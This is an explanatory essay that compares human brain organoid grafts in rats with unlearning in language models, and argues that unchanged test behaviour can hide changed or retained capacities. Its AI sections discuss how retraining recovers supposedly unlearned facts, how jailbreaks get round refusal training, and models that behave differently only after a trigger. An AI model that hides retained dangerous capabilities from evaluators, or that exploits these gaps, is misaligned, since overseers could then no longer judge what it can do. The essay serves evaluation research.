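# When unchanged behaviour hides changed capacities in animals with brain grafts and in modified AI models

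## Brain grafts, changed AI models and the tests applied to them

Neuroscientists can place living human brain tissue in a rat's brain. AI developers can change a finished language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, by training it further. The usual way to find out how either change affected abilities is to test behaviour, with mazes and memory tasks for the rat and sets of questions for the model. Two cases show why the results are hard to interpret.

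In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues report putting small clusters of human brain tissue into newborn rats. The tissue formed connections with the rats' own neurons, and some of the human cells became active when the experimenters moved the rats' whiskers. Yet when the group tested the rats, they found "no discernible locomotor or memory deficits" compared with other rats.

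The other case concerns Llama 3, a language model from Meta. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several methods meant to make the model forget certain facts, and its accuracy on questions about those facts fell. They then retrained it on some of the facts. Its accuracy on the others, which it could not have guessed from the retraining, recovered to at least 88 per cent of its original level, so most of the answers had still been in the model.

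Test scores alone do not establish a system's capacities, meaning roughly what it can do whether or not it ever does it. The model's scores changed, but it was a mistake to infer that the knowledge was gone. The rats' scores stayed the same although their brains had changed, which leaves open whether the animals can do exactly what they could have done without the human tissue.

### Growing an organoid and grafting it

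An organoid is a small cluster of tissue, grown from stem cells, that resembles part of an organ. Biologists often grow brain organoids from induced pluripotent stem cells, which they make by resetting ordinary cells from a donor, such as skin cells, so that they can become almost any type of cell.

In one version of the recipe that Revah and colleagues followed, researchers lift colonies of these cells off their plate and move them to dishes that cells do not stick to, so that they float and clump into balls. For the first days, two chemicals in the fluid block signals that would steer the cells towards other tissues, and the cells start to become neural. From day 6 to day 24, the fluid contains two growth factors that keep the young neural cells multiplying. A different pair then helps the neurons mature until day 42, after which the balls need only a plain nutrient medium. The cells organise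 themselves into something like a patch of developing cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer.

In 2021 the largest brain organoids were about four millimetres across, according to the US National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021), a committee report on the science and ethics of this work. They also lacked important cell types and the orderly circuits of a real brain. An organoid in a dish receives no signals from eyes, skin or whiskers, which limits how far its neurons mature. This is a large part of why researchers transplant organoids into animals.

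The Stanford group transplanted the organoids when they were 30 to 60 days old and the rats were three to seven days old. The rats came from a strain without a working thymus, so their immune systems did not reject foreign tissue. The surgeon opened a window two to three millimetres wide in the skull, above the region of cortex that handles touch, and pricked the membrane underneath. The surgeon then drew the organoid into the tip of a needle and slowly injected it about half a millimetre below the surface of the brain. The rats' age matters because, in the first week of life, nerve fibres from the thalamus (the relay station for the senses) and from other parts of the cortex are still growing into the touch region, so they can grow into the new tissue as well.

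From then on the tissue is a graft and the rat is its host. If working connections form between the two, biologists call the graft integrated. The review *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology* reports that grafted organoids send long fibres through the host's brain, and that host neurons form synapses, the contact points through which neurons signal, on cells in the graft. An integrated graft takes part in the host brain's activity, which is why it might alter what the animal can do.

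A transplant of this kind differs from a chimera as the National Academies use the term. To make a chimera, researchers inject stem cells into a very early animal embryo, before it has a brain. The donor cells mix with the host's cells, and both help form the brain. In one variant, blastocyst complementation, researchers first disable the host cells that would have formed a particular brain region, and the donor cells then form most of that region. As of 2021, such neural chimeras had reached the fetal stage or later only with rodent cells in rodent hosts, and no one could make one with human cells that survived to birth.

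Some writers use "chimeric" more broadly. *Rise of the human-mouse chimeric brain models* (Jiang and Alam, 2022) applies it to mice that received human cells after birth, so the Stanford rats would probably count too. The narrower usage still marks a real difference. An organoid transplant sits in a particular place, visible on a scan, in a brain that had already begun to form without it. In an embryonic chimera, the foreign cells are present from the start of the brain's development and may be spread through the whole organ.

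A five-day-old pup cannot run a maze, so even transplant experiments have no earlier score for the same animal. Experimenters therefore compare rats that have grafts with rats that do not, and test whether the groups differ rather than whether a particular animal changed.

### What the rodent tests measure

Four tests are common in this field. The descriptions of the first three follow the procedures of Revah and colleagues; other laboratories vary the details.

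The open field test is the simplest, and it measures how much a rat moves. The rat spends ten minutes in an empty box, 43 centimetres square, while infrared beams track the distance it covers. Many laboratories also record how much time the rat spends near the walls, as a rough sign of anxiety.

Novel object recognition tests memory, and relies on the fact that rats like to investigate new things. After getting used to the arena, the rat spends five minutes with two identical objects. It goes back to its cage for five minutes. When it returns, one of the objects has given way to a new one, and an observer who does not know which rats have grafts times how long the animal keeps its nose pointed at each object from within two centimetres. The score is

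(time with new object − time with old object) ÷ (time with new object + time with old object).

A rat that spends 30 seconds on the new object and 10 on the old one scores 0.5. One that divides its time equally scores zero, and the experimenter infers that it did not recognise the old object. But the rat may have recognised the old object and simply had no preference for the new one.

Fear conditioning takes three days. On the first day, the rat hears a tone three times and receives a mild electric foot shock 18 seconds after each tone ends. On the second, it returns to the same box with no tone or shock. On the third, it hears the tone again in a box with a different shape, light and smell. Researchers measure freezing, the absence of all movement except breathing. Freezing on day two indicates that the rat remembers the place, and freezing on day three indicates that it remembers the tone.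 A rat that moves little for some other reason will also look frightened, so open field results are useful as well.

The Y maze has three arms that meet in the middle. A rat exploring it freely tends to enter the arm it visited least recently, which requires it to remember where it has just been. The experimenter records the order of the visits and counts how often three consecutive visits cover all three arms. A rat that chose at random between the two arms it was not in would do this half the time.

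These tests can detect the effects of a graft. Jiang and Alam cite an experiment in which mice with human neurons grown from the cells of people with Down syndrome did worse at recognition memory than control mice. But the tests cover a narrow range of ordinary rodent abilities: moving about, remembering an object for five minutes, and learning that a tone means a shock. They are much better at detecting damage to these abilities than at detecting new or improved ones. If an ordinary rat already does well after a five-minute delay, a rat with a far better memory has little room to score higher. The National Academies name two changes that would raise concern, new forms of problem solving and greatly altered social behaviour. The committee found little evidence that either is a realistic prospect in the foreseeable future, but if one did occur, tests in an empty box or a Y-shaped corridor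 would be poorly suited to detecting it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and unlearning

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine the model's output for any given input. The version of Llama 3 that Deeb and Roger mainly used has about eight billion weights.

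An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers during training. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and the algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The first and largest round, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts. A fact learned this way, such as the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948, is spread across a great many numbers that also serve other purposes, so it has no separate entry that an engineer could find and delete.

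Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller scale. A developer trains an already trained model on a narrower set of data, such as a large collection of X-ray images, which changes the weights again. This can be much cheaper than the original training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and mentions a case in which fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000.

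That gap in cost is also the reason for unlearning. If a model has absorbed private records, copyrighted books or instructions for making a weapon, the clean remedy is to remove the material from the training data and train a new model from scratch. But hardly anyone can afford to do that on request for a large model, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead. One method reverses the training step on the unwanted text, which increases the model's errors there, and trains normally on other text to preserve what else the model has learned. Another scrambles the network's internal activity whenever the dangerous subject comes up. A third trains the model on wrong answers.

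What would count as success? Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the strict definition. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F).

The left side is the model after unlearning, and the right side is a model that was never trained on F. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. According to the survey, agreement between the two models on a finite list of questions is not enough to meet the definition.

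The definition fits a request to delete particular documents better than an attempt to remove a whole subject. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, and "untraining" for undoing the influence of given examples. If a thousand documents describe a virus and a developer untrains ten of them, the model should still have information about the virus from the other 990. To unlearn the virus, the model must do no better on the subject than one trained on none of the thousand. People who say that a model "has forgotten" something may have either standard in mind.

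Researchers rarely have a never-trained model to compare with, so they use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage correct. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, guessing scores about 25 per cent. A study of unlearning normally reports two scores, one for what the model should have lost and one for what it should have kept. Deeb and Roger, for example, focused on cases where accuracy on the material to be kept had dropped by no more than five per cent.

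A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data, and understate it if the model has learned to refuse or garble its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

### Three claims

With the tests in view, it is possible to separate three claims that people often run together when they report that an altered rat or model performs as before:

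1. No difference was found on these tests.
2. There would be no difference on any test.
3. The capacities are the same.

A finding of unchanged behaviour means that certain animals or models did certain tasks and the statistics showed no clear difference. A real difference can still exist on those same tasks if the groups were small or the scores varied widely. Xu and colleagues describe a corresponding limit for unlearning, where a model's passing result supports a claim of removal only for the routes, conditions and times that the evaluators tried.

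Any conclusion about capacities drawn from a test is a prediction about tasks that haven't been tested. The four rodent tests provide little evidence of how a rat with a graft would fare in a large group of other rats or on a ten-step puzzle. A model that fails every multiple-choice question about a virus might still answer questions asked in another language.

The claim about capacities goes further still, because a capacity can depend on conditions that no test of the system in its current state would create. For example, a model might fail to produce a forgotten fact however the prompt is worded, yet produce it after a little retraining on other facts. Whether the model had the capacity all along depends on which conditions are included, so these have to be stated. A difference in behaviour also does not prove a difference in capacity. A nervous rat and a calm one may be equally able to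 learn a maze but score differently because only the calm one explores it.

Researchers can usually establish whether an animal's or a model's behaviour has changed on the tests they ran, but ethics committees, regulators and the public mostly want to know whether its capacities have changed. It is unclear what evidence would justify a conclusion about capacities from those test results. It might be more searching tests of behaviour, measurements inside the brain or the network, the record of how the system was made, or some combination of them.

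## What a capacity is and how it can exist without showing

A glass that sits on a shelf for fifty years is fragile the whole time, even if it never breaks. To call it fragile is to say how it would behave if someone hit it. Abilities seem to work in much the same way. A rat can solve a maze if it would reach the end when an experimenter put it at the start. A model can name the year in which the World Health Organization began if it would give the right year when a user asked. The general pattern is:

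A thing can do X if, and only if, it would do X when conditions C hold.

Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis. They mostly discuss it for "dispositions" such as fragility and keep "ability" for the actions of agents, but similar problems arise for both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the analysis. If they were right, an experimenter could find out whether a system had some capacity just by bringing about C and watching.

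The analysis is false in both directions, because a thing can have a capacity and fail to show it when C holds, and it can produce the right behaviour without having the capacity. The standard counterexamples are called masks, finks and mimics, and all have counterparts in tests on animals and models.

### Masks, finks and mimics

A glass wrapped in packing material does not break when hit, although the glass itself has not changed. The philosopher Mark Johnston called the packing a mask. Others, including Bird in *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004), speak of antidotes. A person who has taken the right drug can swallow arsenic and live, though the arsenic is as poisonous as before. Bird's example from human psychology is an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin and holds back when someone provokes him. His temper is as bad as ever, but he does not show it.

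A language model can have a mask too. Companies often run a content filter, a separate program that reads each of the model's answers and blocks objectionable ones. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a filter that catches every harmful answer. Users would never see one, but the model's weights would be unchanged.

A fink, by contrast, removes the capacity itself as soon as the test begins. C. B. Martin, who introduced the idea, described a device attached to a live electrical wire, which is a wire that would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it. The device detects the touch and immediately makes the wire dead, so the wire is live only when nothing is touching it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, observed that a fast circuit breaker does nearly the same thing. A current takes some time to electrocute a person,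 and the breaker cuts it off part-way through.

Bird's irascible man has a finkish temper if, instead of biting his tongue, he takes a drug that changes his brain chemistry before he can get angry. A developer could build a finkish model with software that recognises a question about nerve agents, loads weights saved before the model learned any chemistry, and restores the newer weights afterwards.

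Martin's device can also run in reverse and make a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The test then creates what it was meant to detect. Experimenters have more reason to worry about this version. Someone who gives a rat thirty runs in a maze to find out whether it can solve it may teach it the solution. A relearning test carries the same risk, since it retrains a model to find out what the model still knows. Deeb and Roger guarded against this by retraining on facts that gave no clue to the facts they then tested.

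The third counterexample is the mimic. Lewis imagines a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, but it is not fragile in the ordinary sense.

A rat can get a perfect score in the Y maze from the previous section without needing to remember anything. Suppose damage on one side of its brain makes it turn left at every junction. It will then visit the three arms in strict rotation, so any three consecutive visits will cover all of them.

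Memorisation is the most common mimic of a capacity in models. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of cause-and-effect questions, so a high score on that set was poor evidence that it could reason about causes. They also discuss BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote to make these rules fail.

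Some philosophers think the analysis can be saved by adding "and nothing interferes". On their view, the wrapped glass has only the disposition to break if someone hits it without the packing. Lewis suspects that the disagreement about masks is partly one of book-keeping. But Bird points out that nobody could list every possible antidote to every poison, and that even a complete list would cause a problem. Cobra venom would kill a man who had taken dimercaprol, which counteracts arsenic. If being poisonous meant killing people whose bodies contain no antidote to any poison, the venom's being poisonous could not explain his death, because he had taken one.

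Researchers cannot check the claim that an animal or model would do X if nothing interfered. They can only say which interferences they removed before they tested it.

Lewis's own repair deals with finks by appealing to a thing's internal properties. Roughly, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it has some internal property B such that, if the stimulus came and B lasted long enough, the two together would cause the response. He calls B the causal basis. For a glass, B is a feature of its molecular structure. For an animal, it presumably lies in the connections between neurons, and for a model, in the weights.

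Lewis uses an example to show why B must be internal. Two identical glasses come from one production line, and a sorcerer who likes one of them will cast a spell to harden it if anyone ever hits it. Only that glass would survive a blow, but it seems wrong to say that the glasses themselves differ, since the whole difference lies in the sorcerer. Bird notes that the repair does not help with masks, because a wrapped glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and still does not break.

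### Having an ability and being in a position to use it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest court, with no racket, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. When she is on the service line with a racket and a ball, she has both.

Researchers observe specific abilities in behaviour tests and infer general ones from them. Harding and Sharadin describe a model with the perfect content filter as keeping its general ability to produce harmful text but lacking the specific ability to do so in the setting where the company runs it. The specific ability may be all that matters to someone who only uses the company's website, but someone who worries that a thief will copy the weights and run them without the filter needs to know about the general ability.

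Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says, including slips caused by tiredness and distraction. Harding and Sharadin extend the distinction to other abilities. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he keeps his expertise while he is there.

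A language model's performance also depends on the test conditions. Its score can rise when the prompt includes a few worked examples, or when it writes out its reasoning before it answers. A "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse, can produce answers that an ordinary request does not. The weights are the same in all these cases, so it is natural to say that the model's competence is also the same. A low score may therefore reflect how the testers asked.

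Aristotle drew a much older distinction between two ways of potentially knowing something, which differ in how far the capacity is from being used. A child who has never heard Greek has the potential to speak it, because people can learn languages. A Greek who is asleep has that potential in a stronger sense, because he only has to wake up, whereas the child needs years of teaching. Neither is speaking, so an observer would record the same behaviour for both.

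An unlearned model fits neither description well. Unlike the sleeper, it does not produce the missing facts when asked. But a little retraining may bring them back, far less than the child needs. Any useful definition of a capacity must allow for cases in between.

### The device that never fires

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, used a thought experiment to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The thought experiment bears closely on grafts and altered models because it involves a change to a person's situation that doesn't affect anything the person does.

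A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not interfere, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He can tell which way Jones is leaning, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide for it. Frankfurt leaves the method open. Black could use a threat, a potion or hypnosis, or manipulate Jones's brain directly. In a popular later version, Black has already put a device in Jones's brain and will switch it on if he has to.

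Black never has to use the device, because Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible for the action, although he could not have avoided it.

That day, Jones does exactly what he would have done without the device, and for the same reasons. Whether or not he is responsible, has he lost the ability to refrain?

Frankfurt assumes that he has. The philosopher Michael Fara disagrees. On Fara's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on abilities, people are able to do something in certain circumstances if they are disposed to do it when they try to in those circumstances. Before the operation, Jones was disposed to refrain from things when he tried to refrain. The idle device has done nothing to whatever it is in his brain that gives him this disposition. So he still has it, just as the wrapped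 glass is still fragile. If Jones did start to decide against the action, the device would stop him, but then it would be masking an ability that he had all along. (If it worked by rewiring his neurons on the spot, it would be a fink.)

This answer has met several objections. Randolph Clarke grants that Jones may keep some general capacity, but Jones did not install the device and has no control over what it does. In that case, Clarke writes, "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity". Calling this an ability to do otherwise uses "ability" in a weaker sense than people normally do.

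A defender of Fara can reply that Jones has the general ability to refrain but lacks the specific one, like the tennis player without a racket. That seems right, and it means Clarke and Fara need not disagree about any fact concerning Jones's brain or behaviour. It is still worth arguing about which sense of "able" matters for blame, but a report on what Jones can do could give both answers, with the conditions each one assumes.

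Another objection was originally aimed at an older theory, which says that people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological horror of small red sweets, which remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so it is odd to say that he is able to take one. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that accounts like Fara's inherit some of the older theory's problems. Fara believes that his version can handle Lehrer's case, but Clarke has doubts.

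For altered brains and models, the most important objection is about where the interference comes from. Packing material is separate from the glass, but a device in Jones's brain may not be separate from Jones. Suppose the interference comes from an addiction instead. An addict takes a drug willingly, but the craving would have overwhelmed any attempt to stop. It is much less tempting to say that this addict has the ability to refrain and that the addiction merely masks it.

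Handfield and Bird make a similar point about what it is to follow a rule in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. Some philosophers hold that people have a disposition to follow the rule correctly, which their other dispositions sometimes mask. Handfield and Bird reply that this cannot be so when the interfering dispositions are intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent. In that case, they argue, the person just has a more complicated disposition than we thought. Lewis, by contrast, accepts that a glass can have one internal property that would make it break when struck and another that would remove the first before the glass broke. He is content to say that such a glass is disposed both to break and not to break.

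The dispute matters because fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so training a model to refuse questions adds no separate part that an engineer could remove. If Handfield and Bird's reasoning about people also applies to models, lasting suppression of this kind would not count as a mask. If Lewis's reasoning applies instead, one set of weights can hold both the knowledge and what keeps it from showing. It is hard to see what experiment would decide between them, but an experiment can show how much it takes to bring the behaviour back, which is a better basis for a definition.

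### When a language model has a capability

Engineers often define a model's capabilities by its results. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), for instance, defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. This suits the paper's purpose of finding a model's weak spots and choosing training data to fix them. A single wrong answer may be an accident, so it makes sense to look for patterns. But under this definition, a model that reliably fails to give a fact lacks the capability even if the fact is only suppressed, not gone from its weights.

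Harding and Sharadin offer a less restrictive account. They define the model as the mathematical function fixed by its weights and design. They treat the wording of the prompt, the way the software picks words from the model's output, and any content filters as background conditions, like the lighting in the room with the vases.

An obvious proposal would be that a model can do X if it does X reliably under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most people in the field hold something like this view, and they show that it is too generous. Consider a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which happens to be correct, but it has not added anything. Their own analysis has an extra condition:

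A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was aimed at doing X.

For short, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries", without implying will or effort. Their test counts an output as an attempt at X if it changes when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the input changes in a way that does not. If a model is adding, its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model instructed to output 57 fails this test because it still outputs 57 when the numbers change.

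To evaluate a model, researchers ask it many questions under several sets of background conditions and discard every output that was not an attempt to answer. If the remaining attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions, the model has the capability. Harding and Sharadin add that the result means less if only a few attempts remain.

The account works well for ordinary chatbots. Developers commonly fine-tune chatbots on people's judgments of which answers are better, which makes the chatbots much less likely to produce output such as hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly leaves the underlying capability alone and changes how often the model tries. Such fine-tuning changes the weights much less than earlier training did, a little more fine-tuning can undo it, and jailbreaks get around it.

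Harding and Sharadin raise a case against their own analysis that resembles Lehrer's example of the man and the red sweets. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. They think we would want to say that the model had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case it has the ability on their analysis. They are not sure that the question of what would happen if it tried has a definite answer.

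They mention a possible amendment, from earlier work on the word "can". It requires that the model have some action practically available that would result in X if the model tried it. For a language model, they suggest measuring an action's availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. A perfectly trained model gives those outputs almost no probability, so on the amended account it lacks the ability.

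That may be the right verdict about the word "ability", but it leaves out a difference that a regulator would want to know about. Suppose two models refuse every question about explosives, however a user asks. One learned a great deal of chemistry in its original training, and the other never saw any. The evaluation procedure discards all their outputs, since none is an attempt, and has nothing left to score. On the amended account, neither model has the ability. But an hour of fine-tuning might enable the model that learned chemistry to give competent instructions for making a bomb and leave the other producing nonsense.

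In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin say that fine-tuning, strictly speaking, produces a new model, so its abilities are not those of the old one. But they add that if very little computation is enough to make the new model succeed, that is indirect evidence that the old one already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. This point deserves to be in the definition itself rather than in a footnote.

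### A working definition

Whether a person can do something has no single correct answer until we say which facts we are holding fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes a man who hands his wallet to a mugger. In one sense he could have refused, because he had control of his arm and knew how to say no. But he was a reasonable man who valued his life more than his money, and if we hold that fixed as well, he could not have refused.

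The amount of effort needs stating too. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), whether a model can solve a problem depends on its probability of getting it right under a limited budget of computation. Problems with a probability near zero are effectively out of reach, and problems above some chosen threshold are ones the model can reliably solve. In between are those it solves now and then. For these, the number of attempts makes a great difference. If a model succeeds once in a thousand independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

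1 − 0.999^k

which is 0.1 per cent for one attempt, about 63 per cent for a thousand, and over 99 per cent for five thousand. Whether it "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts it gets, and on whether anyone is able to recognise the right answer among all the wrong ones.

Putting this together gives the definition that the following sections use:

Whether a system has a capacity depends on a range of conditions C and a limit B on help and retraining. The system has the capacity to do X if, under at least one condition in C and within the limit B, it does X reliably. The help must not supply the answer, and the success must not be a coincidence.

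The range C sets which masks researchers may remove. For a model, it might include every possible prompt but not the removal of a content filter. For a rat, it might include other mazes, a larger group of companions or a longer delay between seeing an object and seeing it again. The budget B covers anything extra the system gets, such as worked examples in a prompt, retraining steps or practice runs in a maze. A budget of zero gives the capacities the system already has. The clause about help supplying the answer is there because of Martin's reverse device, and the clause about coincidence is there because of mimics.

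With a large enough budget, almost everything has every capacity. Aristotle's child can speak Greek if the budget includes ten years in Athens, and a network with random weights can do chemistry if it includes a full course of training. Budgets are therefore most useful for comparing systems. Suppose one model needs 100 steps of retraining before it answers questions about a virus, and another needs 10,000. With a budget of 50 steps, neither has the capacity, with 1,000 only the first does, and with 100,000 both do. Anyone who says that the two models have the same or different capacities ought to specify the budget.

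This makes a capacity depend on numbers that somebody has to choose, which some philosophers will dislike, but the choice need not be arbitrary. A company worried about ordinary users can set the budget at what a patient person could do with prompts. If it plans to publish the weights, it needs to set a much larger budget, because anyone will be able to download and retrain them.

### Four combinations of behaviour and capacity

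Behaviour and capacity can vary independently. Each case in the table compares an altered system with another system, and "behaviour" means behaviour on the tests the researchers ran.

| | Capacity the same | Capacity different |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour the same** | The same weights running on two different computers | An unlearned model compared with a never-trained model; a fine-tuned model that behaves differently only after a trigger |
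| **Behaviour different** | An unlearned model compared with the original model; a chatbot after training to refuse; the irascible man who bites his tongue | A never-trained model compared with the original model |

Deeb and Roger's unlearned model behaved differently from the original Llama 3 but had largely kept the capacity to answer correctly after a small amount of retraining. The strict definition of unlearning calls for a comparison with a model that was never trained on the facts. If unlearning succeeds in changing the model's answers, both models do badly on the questions, so their behaviour is the same. Their capacities still differ, because the same retraining would not give the second model facts that were not in its training data.

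Both descriptions are correct, and they can make the same result sound like a success or a failure. A developer can truthfully report that a model now behaves as if it had never seen some private records, while a critic can truthfully report that the model still contains them. For the people whose records these are, it is more useful to compare the model with one that was never trained on them, provided that both models get the same retraining before the comparison.

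Jones is missing from the table because his place depends on which situations C includes. If C includes only situations in which Black's device is in place and ready, Jones has lost the capacity to refrain and belongs with the triggered model. If C also includes situations in which a surgeon has removed the device, he has the same capacity as before.

The Stanford rats belong somewhere in the top row, but the tests do not show in which column. The choice of comparison also matters. A rat with a graft may differ from a rat that has had no operation because of the human tissue or because of the surgery. If the comparison rat had the same surgery but received no tissue, only the tissue can explain a difference. The range of conditions matters too, because experimenters can make the neurons in a graft respond to light. A rat with such a graft might match its companions on every test in an ordinary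 room and still have a capacity that they lack, once C includes switching on the light.

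## Human brain tissue in rodents and what the behaviour tests found

The Stanford rats did as well as other rats on ordinary tests, but the same group showed that activity in the grafts could change the animals' behaviour. Other laboratories have reported that human cells made mice more fearful, or quicker to learn. The experimenters used different kinds of cell, put them in different parts of the brain and waited for different lengths of time. They also chose different comparison animals, which matters a great deal.

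### The Stanford rats

Revah and colleagues scanned 72 rats about two months after surgery and found a graft in 81 per cent of them. Of these grafts, 87 per cent lay in the cortex, and the group excluded the rest from its later analyses. Repeated scans of the same animals showed that the grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months. The rats' blood vessels grew into the human tissue. The human neurons grew larger than neurons of the same age kept in a dish, and their dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, had six times the total length.

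The group used slices of living brain to test whether signals passed between the rat and the graft. When they stimulated nerve fibres from the rat, human neurons responded, and a drug that blocks one of the main receptors for incoming signals stopped the response. To test the opposite direction, they shone light on fibres from human neurons that carried a light-sensitive protein, and rat neurons responded after about seven milliseconds. Tests with two more drugs, one that stops nerve impulses and one that lets the lit fibre endings release their signal anyway, indicated that some of these connections were direct.

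Sensory signals also reached the graft. In anaesthetised rats, about 54 per cent of the human neurons identified with light fired more often after the whiskers moved. Their firing peaked about 650 milliseconds after the movement.

The behaviour tests compared nine rats with grafts and eleven without. The two groups covered similar distances in the open field, showed a similar preference for new objects and froze for similar amounts of time in fear conditioning. None of the differences was statistically significant, though tests on groups this small can easily miss a real difference. Electrical recordings from three rats in each group showed no seizures.

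According to the paper's methods section, the rats entered the open field more than 90 days after the transplant. The paper reports the absence of deficits in the same sentence as the rats' survival rate at 12 months, which might wrongly suggest that they were tested at about a year old. Shen and Kokaia (2025), in *Brain Organoid Transplantation*, a systematic review of 24 studies, also date the test to 90 days. At 90 days, the human tissue was four to five months old, including the organoids' time in the dish. The measurements of large, mature-looking neurons came from tissue of seven or eight months, and the whisker recordings came from rats at least 140 days after surgery. The grafts may well have been less developed in the behaviour tests than in the rest of the paper.

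Revah and colleagues describe the comparison rats as non-transplanted and do not say whether they had surgery without a graft. If they did not, a small benefit from the tissue could have cancelled a small harm from the operation, leaving the two groups with similar scores.

The tests also had little to do with touch, which is handled by the part of the brain that received the graft. In the object test, the rats had to tell a green tower from a white bottle. These differed in shape, texture and appearance, so a rat with a poor sense of touch could have recognised them by sight. Having rats tell rough surfaces from smooth ones, using only the whiskers that send signals to the graft's side of the brain, would have been more likely to detect a change.

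### Stimulating the graft with light

One experiment in the same paper did show an influence on behaviour. It used optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein and can then make them fire by shining light on them.

Nine rats had grafts with a protein that responds to blue light, and nine others had grafts with a fluorescent marker that does not make neurons fire. At least 90 days after the transplant, the researchers implanted an optical fibre in each graft. The rats had access to water for only an hour a day and first learned to lick a spout for a drink.

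Then the main training began. Each time a rat put its nose into a port, it received five seconds of flashes through the fibre, either blue or red, in random order. If it licked during the blue flashes, it got water once they stopped. Licking during the red flashes earned nothing. The rats had one session a day for 15 days, with up to 150 trials of each colour in a session. The score was

(licks during blue − licks during red) ÷ (licks during blue + licks during red).

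A rat counted as having learned the task if it scored above 0.2, meaning more than three licks during blue light for every two during red, on two days in a row. On the first day, the colour made no difference to either group's licking. By the end, eight of the nine rats with light-sensitive grafts had learned the task and none of the other nine had.

Both groups had human grafts and received the same flashes, so the result is hard to attribute to the rats seeing the light through their skulls or feeling its warmth. The comparison group could have used those cues to learn the task too. The only signal the groups did not share was the firing of the human neurons.

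Activity in a graft can therefore guide what a rat does. The ordinary tests could hardly have detected this, because nobody was switching the graft on in the open field and nothing a rat wanted depended on what its human neurons were doing. On the previous section's definition, the two groups of nine differ in capacity if the conditions include blue light in the graft and the budget includes 15 days of training. Without training, they showed no difference even with the light on. The training may also have created part of the difference rather than only revealing it, since two weeks of rewards could have strengthened the connections from the graft to the rat's own neurons.

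Hongjun Song, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had no part in the research, said in The Transmitter's *human cortical organoids forge functional circuits in rat brains* that the work shows organoids can integrate into a rodent's circuits, "including contribution to animal behavior". That is right about a graft that an experimenter is driving with a laser. But ten flashes a second for five seconds is a strong, artificial signal, and animals can also learn to respond when someone stimulates their own cortex with an electrode. The experiment shows that a rat can use activity in the graft. The paper's only evidence on whether the graft's own activity, without the laser, affects the rat comes from the ordinary tests.

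### Grafts in adult mice

Mansour, Gonçalves and colleagues (2018) described transplants into adult mice in *An in vivo model of functional and vascularized human brain organoids*, four years before the rat study. About 92 per cent of the mice lived more than 180 days after the operation. The group tested the mice on a Barnes maze, a circular platform with 20 holes around its edge. One hole leads to an escape tunnel and the rest are dead ends. The experimenter gently guides the mouse to the right hole, then leaves it to find the hole by itself.

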